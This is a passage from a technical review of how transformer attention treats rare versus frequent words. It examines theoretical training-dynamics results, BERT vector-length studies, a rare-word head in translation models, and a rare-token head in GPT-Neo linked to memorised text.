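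The theory's predictions match IDF more closely than they match corpus frequency, but only for infinitely long texts, where every word that can occur does. "Judge" and "tort" would appear in half of such texts and "said" and "Antwerp" in all of them, so IDF would separate distinctive words from common ones perfectly. But "Antwerp" appears in only a third of 20-word texts, which gives it a higher IDF than "judge". The long-text assumption is least realistic for rare words, which are missing from most texts where they could occur.

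The example also shows how a head could come to score rare words above frequent ones even if training never raised a rare word's score. By the time "judge" has gained 0.5, "said" has lost 1 and "Antwerp" only 0.01, so "Antwerp" now scores much higher than "said". Lowering the scores of frequent, uninformative words across a whole vocabulary would produce a negative correlation between score and frequency. This could explain the correlation of −0.68 that Kamoda and colleagues found in a first-layer head of GPT-2.

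In real training data, rare words can also appear distinct by accident. A word that occurs only once has occurred with only one next token, so it counts as distinct even if it doesn't help predict that token. Tian and colleagues expect large datasets to reveal that such associations are false, but this will take the most data for the rarest words.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an even clearer case of informative words that are not rare. A one-layer model learns to decide whether two target words both occur in a text. Each target word occurs in two-thirds of the texts, a common word occurs in all of them, and each irrelevant word occurs only once in the training set. During training, the attention scores between the two target words rise, while their scores for the common word fall. *Attention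 with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) contains a similar result for texts labelled positive or negative, where attention selects the tokens that point to a single label.

### How well the assumptions hold

Tian and colleagues assume that the model has no information about position, that texts are very long, and that the output layer learns much faster than attention. Their main analysis also leaves out the residual connection, which in a real transformer adds a token's own vector to the output of attention.

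Later work supports the assumption about the output layer. Yang and colleagues started all the attention matrices and the output layer at random values and trained them together. Attention hardly changed until the output layer had learned to classify every training text correctly. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), a single update of the attention layer was enough to learn a task after the output layer had been updated, but learning failed when attention was trained first.

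The proof also requires the word proportions of different classes to be only weakly similar. With two classes, the cosine similarity of their proportions must be below 0.5, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no words in common. Ordinary English texts are much more alike than that, because a few words such as "the" and "of" dominate nearly all of them. The invented example meets the condition only because "judge" makes up an unrealistic 60 per cent of the legal texts.

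The check on real text was also limited. Tian and colleagues trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Attention in the first layer became concentrated on fewer tokens and then stopped changing, even though the learning rate stayed the same. In the one-layer models, higher learning rates gave more concentrated attention, as the theory predicts. But these measurements don't show which tokens received the attention, so a head that concentrated on a common word like "the" would have passed the same test.

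An experiment on artificial data with 30 tokens and two classes tested which tokens attention settles on. Attention settled on the most probable distinct tokens when the model was trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. With Adam, a training method widely used for language models, attention settled on different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on the learning rate.

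*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, removes some of the restrictions by including the residual connection and the nonlinear layer that follows attention. The pull on a token is now the product of how strongly the token indicates the target output and how often it occurs with the query token. This resembles TF-IDF, except that IDF measures how well a word separates documents, whereas the first factor here measures how strongly it indicates a particular output.

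With nonlinear layers, attention first narrows to the tokens that occur most often with the query token, then spreads to less frequent ones. This pattern appeared in one-layer models trained on WikiText and was less pronounced in training checkpoints of four larger models (OPT-2.7B and three sizes of Pythia).

### Attention focuses on frequent tokens, then spreads

Chen and colleagues generate their texts with a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it. With a fixed probability, the next token repeats the current one. Otherwise it is drawn at random, with a fixed frequency π_i for each token *i* and one token more frequent than all the others. Their model also has one layer and no position information, and they too assume very long texts. But they keep the token vectors, the query and key matrices and the output matrix separate, and they start all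 of them at tiny random values.

Learning then goes through four stages. In the first, all token vectors line up in one direction, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. Attention hardly changes, and the model learns to predict every token at its overall frequency, whatever came before.

In the second stage, attention starts to grow. Frequent tokens have the longest vectors, so they get the highest scores. The score that token *i* gives token *j* is proportional to π_i π_j, the product of their frequencies. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. At these frequencies, uniform attention would already give the most frequent token 0.75 of the total. If each score were four times the product of the two frequencies, the most frequent token would give 0.95 of its attention to itself, while the rarest token's attention would hardly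 change. If the scores kept growing in the same proportions, every token would end up attending only to the most frequent one.

That does not happen, because the token vectors change too. In the third stage, the vector of the most frequent token moves in the opposite direction from the others. The vectors of the less frequent tokens shrink, and these tokens attend less to the most frequent one. In the fourth stage, small differences in frequency among the remaining tokens let their vectors leave the shared line, and the model begins to distinguish them. The cycle can then repeat with the next most frequent token.

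In the four-token experiment, every query token's attention to the most frequent token rose between training steps 350 and 550. The other tokens' attention to it then fell, and the vector lengths went through the same cycle for the second token and then for the rest. Chen and colleagues used Adam, so the cycles do not depend on the idealised gradient descent assumed in the proofs.

They then trained the same simplified model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, and tracked three of the most frequent tokens and three of medium frequency. On WikiText, attention from the token "continue" first spread out, then focused on whitespace, spread again, and finally settled on "continue" itself. The pattern on TinyStories was similar. This supports the idea that attention favors very frequent tokens early in training on real text, at least in a one-layer model.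 None of the tracked tokens was rare, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much attention rare words receive at any stage.

### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they describe different data and different states of the model.

| | *Scan and Snap* | *Focus and Dilution* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What determines the next token | the query token and the contextual tokens | the current token and chance |
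| Distinct tokens | at least one | none |
| Output layer when attention starts to move | can already separate the next tokens | predicts only overall frequencies |
| Tokens that gain attention first | frequent distinct tokens | the most frequent token |
| Later development | attention almost freezes | attention spreads and the cycle repeats |

In the Markov chain, any token can follow any other, so every contextual token is common in the sense of Tian and colleagues. Their theorem requires at least one distinct token and therefore does not apply to these texts.

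The predictions also depend on what the output layer has learned. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the output layer has learned only token frequencies when attention starts to grow. Tian and colleagues assume that the output layer is already trained far beyond attention and can use differences between contexts.

Ordinary text contains frequent words that carry little information and less frequent words that carry a lot. A model might therefore attend first to the most frequent tokens, then to informative ones once its output layer can use them. This sequence would reconcile the two results, but neither paper demonstrates it. A researcher could test it by measuring attention to frequent words like "said" and informative words like "judge" across the saved checkpoints of a single model, comparing each with the share it would receive if attention were uniform.

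Both analyses predict a disadvantage for rare words. Tian and colleagues find that an informative word gains attention faster the more often it occurs, and Chen and colleagues find that the model learns tokens roughly in order of frequency. Training on finite data probably increases the disadvantage. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the vectors of the rarest tokens receive about a millionth of the training signal that those of the most frequent tokens receive, and reports that the vectors of rare tokens shrink during training while those of frequent tokens grow. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) models the extreme case, defining a rare token as one that never occurs twice in training. A model cannot learn an association specific to such a token and reuse it.

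### Fine-tuning on obscure names can reduce attention to names

Training on rare names can also teach a model to attend less to names. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied how fine-tuning on questions about facts affects a model that has already learned those facts from ordinary text. They split each fact into a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Vanessa Angel", "occupation" and "actor".

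Ghosal and colleagues analyse a one-layer model in which a question consists of two tokens, one for the subject and one for the relation being asked about. The subject's value vector stores what the model learned about the subject earlier. They call a fact *salient* to the extent that this vector favours the correct answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, salience has a lower bound that rises with the number of times the model has been trained on the fact.

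Each step of fine-tuning moves attention towards whichever token more strongly favours the correct answer. Suppose "actor" and "singer" are the only possible answers and "actor" is correct. If the wording favours "actor" by 2 units and a famous subject favours it by 4, the step raises attention to the subject. If the subject is obscure and favours "actor" by only 1, the step lowers attention to the subject, and the model learns to guess from the wording.

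A training step on an obscure person also changes the score of the wording token. That token appears in every question about occupations, so training on obscure people lowers attention to famous people too. In the one-layer model, the answer becomes wrong once attention to the subject falls below a threshold. This threshold is higher for less salient facts, so they are affected most.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, separately on two sets of questions with the same three answers: "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One set asked about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones, such as Edwin Wallock. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects was right 44.5 per cent of the time and the model trained on obscure subjects 37.4 per cent. The original model scored 20.1 per cent, so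 even the obscure questions helped overall.

The attention weights changed as predicted. Ghosal and colleagues took the largest weight on any token of the subject's name and averaged it over the heads in each layer. The model trained on popular subjects gave names more attention than the one trained on obscure subjects. A name that splits into more tokens has more chances of a large weight, but name length cannot explain the difference because both models were tested on the same questions. Something other than attention may have caused the extra errors, because fine-tuning also changed other parts of the model.

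This experiment compared two models on the same names, so it does not show that either model attends less to obscure names than to famous ones. It is still relevant to the rare-word hypothesis because attention to a name grows when the model has already stored something useful about it, and a model has had fewer chances to store such information about rare names.

### From one layer to large models

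Theories of one-layer models can identify pressures that training puts on attention and predict what should change when the data change. Ghosal and colleagues' prediction held in a model far larger than the one in their proofs. Such theories are most useful when, like theirs, they predict the direction of a difference between two models that researchers can train and compare.

It is much less useful for predicting which words a given large model attends to. Beyond the first layer, attention falls on vectors that mix several words, so "distinct" would have to apply to these mixtures and not just to words. Large models also have many heads. Tian and colleagues suggest that heads with different random starting scores will settle on different combinations of tokens. If so, a rule for one head does not give the average over all of them. Since both analyses leave out position, they cannot explain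 why the first token of a text often becomes an attention sink.

Trained models also show little sign of a general rule for rare words. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) compared attention patterns for rare and frequent tokens in the layers before a model's final processing step. The patterns had a correlation of 0.89. The paper also compared Gini coefficients, which are 0 when attention is uniform and close to 1 when one token receives nearly all of it. They were 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for frequent ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But two heads can concentrate their attention equally strongly on different words, so comparing Gini coefficients could miss a head that singles out rare ones.

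## Average attention, vector length and word frequency

In their 2020 study of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no relationship between a token's corpus frequency and the average attention weight it receives. But they found a strong relationship between frequency and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies, with rarer tokens tending to have longer vectors. A rare word can therefore add more to BERT's attention output than a common one with the same weight.

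### Weight times length

A head's output is a sum of weighted vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues write it as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where x_j is the vector at position *j* when it enters the layer. The matrix W^V and the constant b^V turn it into a value vector, and W^O converts the value vector back to the model's full vector size. The contribution of token *j* is the length of its term in the sum, which is a_ij multiplied by the length of f(x_j).

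This invented example has two tokens and vectors of two numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | Vector f(x) | Length | Weighted vector | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.8 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (−0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| Antwerp | 0.2 | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |

"The" has four times the weight of "Antwerp" but contributes less than half as much to the output. The output, (0.4, 0.6), is the sum of the two weighted vectors.

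The tenfold difference in length is larger than usual. In BERT, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was on average 22 per cent of their mean, so a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length. But in the head with the most variable lengths, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

A translation experiment suggests that multiplying the attention weight by the vector's length gives a better measure of relevance than the weight alone. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times and used its attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent when they chose the German word with the largest weight and 25.0 per cent when they chose the one with the largest product of weight and length. Much of the difference came from the end-of-sentence marker, which often had a large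 weight and a short vector.

### The frequency test in BERT

For the frequency test, Kobayashi and colleagues used the standard BERT-base model and 992 extracts from Wikipedia. The extracts were two consecutive paragraphs each and averaged 122 tokens. They averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all heads and compared both averages with the token's frequency rank in BERT's training data. The most frequent token has rank 1, so a positive correlation means that attention weight or vector length rises with rarity.

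| Rank correlation with frequency rank | All tokens | Without special tokens, full stops and commas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Vector length | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The paper gives the figures for all tokens in its main text and the last column's figures in a footnote. The footnote figures matter more for the rare-word hypothesis because [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas are not words. All four are among the 50 most frequent of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens and receive large weights, so including them hides a weak tendency for rarer words to get more attention.

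Only about one in nine tokens is of this kind, but that is enough to explain the change. If these tokens had held all the lowest frequency ranks and all the largest weights, the correlation would have fallen from 0.28 to about −0.09. It actually fell only to 0.06.

A correlation of 0.28 is still weak, since frequency rank accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in attention rank. The test also did not control for part of speech or position, so BERT may give nouns and verbs somewhat more attention than words like "of" without distinguishing rare nouns from common ones. Pooling the tokens of all the texts probably did not distort this result much, because most extracts were close to the 128-token limit.

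The relationship between word frequency and vector length is much stronger, and it hardly depends on the special tokens and punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT reduces the influence of frequent words through the length of their vectors, not through their attention weights. This only indirectly supports the claim that rarer words contribute more, because they did not report a correlation between frequency and the contribution itself.

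Most of the variation in length arises inside the heads. BERT normalises its token vectors at the end of each layer, so the vectors that enter a head differ less in length than those that leave it. The head's matrices stretch vectors more in some directions than in others. A frequent word's vector can become short because it points in a direction that the matrices shrink.

GPT-2 also seems to store frequency in more than the length of its token vectors. Kamoda and colleagues found that its first normalisation step makes those lengths nearly equal, yet the attention scores calculated after that step still correlate with frequency. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent tokens start with shorter vectors than rare ones, but *TIDE* reports that training shrinks the vectors of rare tokens.

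### How weight and length offset each other

A large attention weight need not mean a large contribution, and the clearest example is [SEP], the marker that separates passages in BERT's input. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between its weight and its vector length was −0.69, so heads that gave it a lot of attention tended to give it a short vector. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens, so a large weight on an ordinary word is not usually offset by a short vector.

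(An appendix describes these figures as correlations between the weight and the already weighted length. That is probably a slip. The weighted length contains the weight as a factor, so for ordinary words the two should have a strong positive correlation, not one of −0.06.)

Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads attend to [SEP] when they have no useful information to add, and the short [SEP] vectors fit this explanation. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its vectors. If [SEP] has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and the other vectors have length 1, the output has a length of at most 0.19. The residual connection then adds this small output to the token's existing vector, which hardly changes.

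### Adding the rest of the layer

Attention is only one part of a transformer layer, and the other parts change how much each token contributes. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the method to the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it. For each position, they compared the length of the vector that came from other positions with the length of the vector that came from the position itself. By attention weights alone, other positions contributed 97 per cent of the result in BERT-base. When the researchers used vector lengths and included the residual connection and normalisation, the figure was 19 per cent. A word's vector therefore changes much less at each layer than the attention weights alone would indicate.

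They also correlated this share of context with frequency rank, leaving out [CLS] and [SEP]. A negative correlation means rarer words take in less context and keep more of their own information.

| Model | Layers | Attention and residual connection | With normalisation as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 24 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| BERT-base | 12 | −0.86 | −0.58 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | −0.43 | −0.03 |
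| BERT-small | 4 | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Rare words kept more of their own information than frequent ones in the two largest models, but the full calculation gave the opposite result in the three smallest. The strength of the effect also varied between models of the same size. Across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, the correlation averaged −0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The choice of text mattered less, with the original BERT-base giving correlations between −0.50 and −0.57 on film reviews, news and a collection of sentences from ten genres.

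Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the results for the larger models as evidence that BERT discounts frequent words. But this test, unlike the one from 2020, measures how much context a word takes in, while the rare-word hypothesis concerns how much attention a word receives from others. A rare word could keep nearly all of its own information and still contribute little to other words. Still, the reversal in small models is a reason not to assume that the correlation of 0.75 holds beyond BERT-base.

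The feed-forward network that follows attention processes each position separately, but the vector it receives is already a mixture of several tokens, and it can strengthen some parts and weaken others. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, estimated these changes in 11 BERT-type models, GPT-2 and OPT, a similar model from Meta. They ranked all pairs of tokens by contribution before and after the feed-forward network. The two rankings had an average correlation of about 0.79 in BERT-base and 0.85 in GPT-2.

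The feed-forward networks often strengthened the links between the parts of a split word and between the words of a fixed expression. This could strengthen the links within rare words and names, which tokenizers often split. But the residual connection and normalisation around the network partly cancelled its effects, so measuring a contribution after the feed-forward network alone can also be misleading.

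### Direction and newer models

Length also leaves out direction. In the two-token example, the vector for "the" points partly against the output, so it makes the output shorter, but the 2020 method still counts it as a contribution of 0.4. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct this by measuring how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the output:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\,\cos(y_i, f(x_j))$$

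The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The scores for all tokens add up to 1. In the example, "Antwerp" scores 1.31 and "the" scores −0.31.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and left the attention sinks in place. Removing the tokens with the highest directional scores generally worsened predictions the most. Attention weights were the least reliable guide, and multiplying them by vector length gave better results but did not match the directional score.

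In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71 per cent of the attention but accounted for 14 per cent of the contribution. For the other tokens, attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variation in the directional score. Multiplying the weight by vector length raised this to 58 per cent, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83 per cent, so direction mattered much more than length for these tokens.

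Length may have less influence in newer models in general. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that value vectors within a head have nearly the same length, except for the first token's. Length could still have a high rank correlation with word frequency, because rank correlation depends only on order. But if the longest vectors were only a few per cent longer than the shortest, the differences in length would have little effect on the output.

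No one appears to have repeated the 2020 frequency test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research on token frequency as concerned with token vectors, outputs and individual neurons. It also mentions two 2025 findings about attention. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, work less well for rare tokens, and Pythia and GPT-2 show no sign of dedicated attention routing for rare tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not test frequency either, but a researcher could calculate their score for every token in an open-weight model and correlate it with general word counts.

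### Names and other parts of speech in GPT-2

Work on parts of speech gives a rough idea of where in a model names receive attention. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head, they calculated the share of attention given to each part of speech. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which made up 57 per cent of the total.

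The five heads that gave the largest shares of their attention to proper nouns were all in the last three layers, while the five that gave the largest shares to determiners, such as "the" and "a", were all in the first four. One head in the tenth layer gave nouns 43 per cent of its attention, compared with an average of 21 per cent across all heads. Thirteen of the 16 parts of speech received more than twice their average share from at least one head.

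Some of the late heads attended to names for a recognisable purpose. One head in the last layer attended from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". Vig and Belinkov suggest that this helps GPT-2 predict the state or country that comes next. Such a head would attend to "Paris" as readily as to "Marietta" if a comma followed each, so its attention to names is not evidence that it tracks rare words.

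The shares also do not show whether GPT-2 favours names or nouns overall, because they depend on how many such words the sentences contain. If 21 per cent of the tokens were nouns, even uniform attention would give nouns an average share of 21 per cent. Comparisons between heads avoid this problem because every head processed the same sentences.

### Attention and counts of word pairs

Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre (2026) report much higher correlations between attention and word statistics in *Decoding Self-Attention*, but they do not test rarity. They trained three miniature GPT-style models, one each on Emmanuel Macron's speeches, Cicero's Latin and Shakespeare's plays. Each model had two attention heads and about six million parameters. For every pair of words, they added up the attention between the two words over the whole training text, then compared the total with how often the words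 occurred near each other. Among the 300 most frequent words, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97.

Adding up the attention makes a high correlation likely whatever the model has learned. Suppose "of" and "the" occur together 1,000 times with an average weight of 0.05, while "crown" and "king" occur together 10 times with an average weight of 0.2. The rarer pair gets four times as much attention each time it occurs, but it occurs so seldom that its total is only 2, compared with 50 for the common pair.

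The correlations were highest when Vanni and colleagues counted only words within one or two places of each other, which suggests that the models attended mostly to nearby words. But some of this comes from the design, because the models read 20-word segments from left to right. In such segments, even uniform attention would give adjacent words nearly four times as much total attention as words ten places apart.

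The published comparison covers only the 300 most frequent words, so it cannot show how the models treat rare ones. To test the rare-word hypothesis, the researchers would have to include rare words and divide each total by the total under uniform attention.

### What an average over heads hides

The weak correlation between frequency and average attention in BERT is compatible with strong preferences in individual heads. If one of the 144 heads gave a rare word ten times its uniform share of attention and the others gave it the uniform share, the average would be only 6 per cent above uniform. In GPT-2, the heads that favoured determiners and the heads that favoured proper nouns were at opposite ends of the model, so an average over all layers would mix the two. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) describes a head with a strong preference for rare tokens in the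 same layer as heads that favoured punctuation and very common words.

Averaging also separates weights from the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged weight and length separately in their frequency test, but the two multiply within each head. These invented figures show what can go wrong with just two heads:

| Token | Weight and length in head A | Weight and length in head B | Average weight | Average length | Average contribution |
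| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antwerp | 0.1 and 1 | 0.4 and 5 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.05 |
| the | 0.4 and 1 | 0.1 and 5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.45 |

The two tokens have the same average attention weight and average vector length, but "Antwerp" contributes more than twice as much because its weight is larger in the head where its vector is longer. A test of whether rarer tokens contribute more therefore has to multiply weight by length in each head before averaging.

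## Single attention heads that favour rare words

Averaging over heads can hide a few that strongly favour rare words, and two studies have found such heads. In 2019, Voita and colleagues found one in each of four translation models. In 2024, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* described another in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model that can recite passages from its training data. The translation result is stronger. Neither research team disabled such a head by itself to see how the model would perform without it.

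### The rare-word head in translation models

Each of these translation models had 48 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, arranged in six layers of eight. Three translated English into Russian, German or French after training on 2.5 million sentence pairs each from WMT, a standard collection of translation data. The fourth translated English into Russian after training on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles.

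Voita and colleagues first ranked the heads by importance, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the word that the model ranks first as the next word of the translation, and divides that score among the units that produced it. Each unit then passes its share back to its own inputs, in proportion to what each input added to its value:

$$r_u = \sum_z \frac{W_{uz}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'z}\,u'}\; r_z$$

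Here u is the value of a unit, z runs over the units it feeds into, W_uz is the weight of the connection and r is relevance. If one input adds 3 to a unit's value and another adds 1, the first receives three quarters of that unit's relevance. A head's importance is its units' share of the total relevance in its layer, averaged over all the words the model generates. The shares are approximate because the calculation ignores the model's nonlinear functions.

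In all four models, one first-layer head was far more important than the other seven, and it pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the paper's other tests, a head "points to" the token it gives the most weight, excluding the end-of-sentence marker.

The researchers counted only sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent, which excludes sentences like "I know what you want", where even the rarest word is common. The last column below shows the result for a head that picks tokens at random from a sentence of average length.

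| Training data | Average sentence length | Points to the rarest token | Points to one of the two rarest | One of the two rarest by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSubtitles | 8 tokens | 66% | 83% | 25% |
| WMT | 24 tokens | not reported | over 50% | 8% |

Picking one head out of 48 is unlikely to explain these figures. The researchers chose the head for its importance, not for its attention to rare words, and the same kind of head appeared in all four models.

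A more serious alternative is that the head simply prefers nouns and verbs. This could look like a preference for rare words because the rarest token in a sentence is usually a content word. If a subtitle had three content words and a head picked one at random, it would find the rarest 33 per cent of the time and one of the two rarest 67 per cent of the time. The actual figures of 66 and 83 per cent suggest that the head also favours rarer content words over more common ones. But Voita and colleagues did not repeat the test among nouns alone, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

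### Why the head's largest weight is low

Most of the important heads put a large share of their attention weight on a single token. In heads that attended to the next or previous word, for example, the largest weight averaged above 0.8. The one clear exception was the rare-word head, whose largest weight was low on average even though it was the most important head in its layer.

Voita and colleagues do not explain this, but a head can give the rarest token more weight than any other token without giving it much. For example, suppose a sentence has one rare word and seven common ones. If a head gave the rare word three times the weight of each common word, the rare word would get a weight of only 0.3. If the sentence had two rare words, each would get even less. The measure also excludes the end-of-sentence marker, so any weight on that marker lowers the figure.

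The low weight is compatible with the 66 per cent, which is the share of cases in which the rarest token received the most weight. A head that gave that token only slightly more weight than the others could have just as high a share.

### What pruning showed

Voita and colleagues tested how many heads a model needs by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continuing training with a penalty on open gates. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed, and a larger penalty closed more of them. They kept the decoder, which generates the translation, fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

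Most heads could be removed with little loss in translation quality. With only 4 of its 48 encoder heads, the subtitle model lost 0.25 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches human ones. On the WMT data, an English-to-Russian model with 10 heads stayed within 0.15 points of the full model.

The subtitle model still had a rare-word head after pruning had reduced its 48 heads to 17. This is weak evidence that the model needs one, because any particular head would have had a 35 per cent chance of remaining if the 17 had been chosen at random. The evidence is better for heads that attend to neighbouring words or follow grammatical relations, because there were more of them and the paper reports that they were the last to be pruned. Its list of key findings mentions both of these roles but not attention to rare words.

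Pruning also changes the heads that remain. Some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well, so a role can pass from a pruned head to a remaining one.

### A head that attends to rare words during recitation

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr and colleagues studied how a model reproduces text it has memorised. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each from the Pile, the public dataset on which GPT-Neo was trained. They gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. They counted a paragraph as memorised if the model reproduced the other 50 tokens exactly, which it did for 442 paragraphs. The comparison group was the 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most the first 10 of those tokens right.

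The researchers then replaced the tokens of each prefix one at a time with random tokens from the vocabulary. One memorised paragraph was the sign-up text for a newsletter about Washington politics. Replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, reduced the number of correctly recited tokens from 50 to 5. On average, though, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than the others, and tokens near the end of the prefix had the largest effect.

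The score in this experiment exaggerates some of the damage because it counts only the tokens before the first mistake. In another newsletter text, the altered continuation scored zero because it began with "03" where the original had "three actions", even though it then followed the original for at least several lines.

Stoehr and colleagues looked for the parts of the model involved in recitation by calculating which weights would have to change most to make the memorised paragraphs less probable without changing the model's predictions for other paragraphs. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out. (Numbering starts at 0, so layer 1 is the second of the model's 12 layers.) In the newsletter text, this head attended to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 of the same layer attended more to punctuation and very common words.

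The researchers suggest that the model may identify each paragraph by a "bag of its rare words" and use this signature to look up the rest. This would explain how changing one distinctive word can disrupt a recitation. But the replacement experiment does not test the idea directly. "Email" is distinctive among the words of its paragraph but not especially rare on the web, and the paper does not compare the average effect of replacing rare and common tokens. A token chosen at random from the vocabulary is also likely to be rare, so replacing "the" with one would add a rare word to the signature.

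### What the correlation of −0.97 measures

The main evidence that head 2 favours rare words is a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each prefix from 0 for the rarest to 49 for the most frequent, and measured the attention from the first generated token to each one. They then summed the attention at each rank across all paragraphs and correlated the totals with the ranks.

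The calculation therefore has at most 50 data points, each a sum over thousands of paragraphs, so it does not show how much attention varies from word to word. The correlation also does not measure how strong the preference is. If a head's average weight fell in even steps from 0.022 at the rarest rank to 0.018 at the most frequent, the correlation would be exactly −1, even though these averages are all within 10% of the 0.02 that uniform attention would give each of 50 tokens.

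Ties cause a further problem. Tokens with the same frequency, including copies of a repeated word, share a rank, and the next token takes the next number, so many prefixes do not use the highest ranks. Those ranks then receive attention from fewer paragraphs, whatever the head does. The invented example below has three prefixes of five tokens each and a head that gives every token a weight of 0.2.

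| Rank | Tokens in prefix A | Tokens in prefix B | Tokens in prefix C | Total attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (rarest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 (most frequent) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The correlation between rank and total attention is −0.65, although the head's attention does not depend on the words. Stoehr and colleagues note that ties often leave some ranks without attention, but they do not correct for this.

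Ties cannot account for the whole result, because all the heads processed the same prefixes and head 2 had the strongest preference for rare tokens. Head 2 therefore probably favours rare tokens more than its neighbours do, though how much more is unclear. Correlating attention with frequency inside each prefix and subtracting the result for uniform attention would give a better estimate. Like the translation study, this one also lacks a control for part of speech, and "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers" are all nouns or verbs.

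### Whether recitation depends on the head

Even if head 2 favours rare words, recitation may not depend on that preference. The component that stood out in the recitation finding was the head's value matrix, which affects what the head passes on but not where it attends.

Stoehr and colleagues also tried activation patching at the position of the replaced token in 50 paragraphs. The paper acknowledges that this test pointed to other components, but its limitations section says the various methods point to similar ones.

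A fine-tuning experiment further supported the calculation that singled out head 2. Training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest calculated effect made the model forget memorised paragraphs at least as well as training all the weights, while training a random 0.1 per cent did not work. But the selected weights could come from anywhere in the model, so this result is not specific to head 2 either.

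Later work also finds that early layers matter for memorisation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorisation. Changing a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers, removed memorised text from the final model. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare the information for exact recitation and later ones turn it into output. Neither result depends on a head that attends to rare words.

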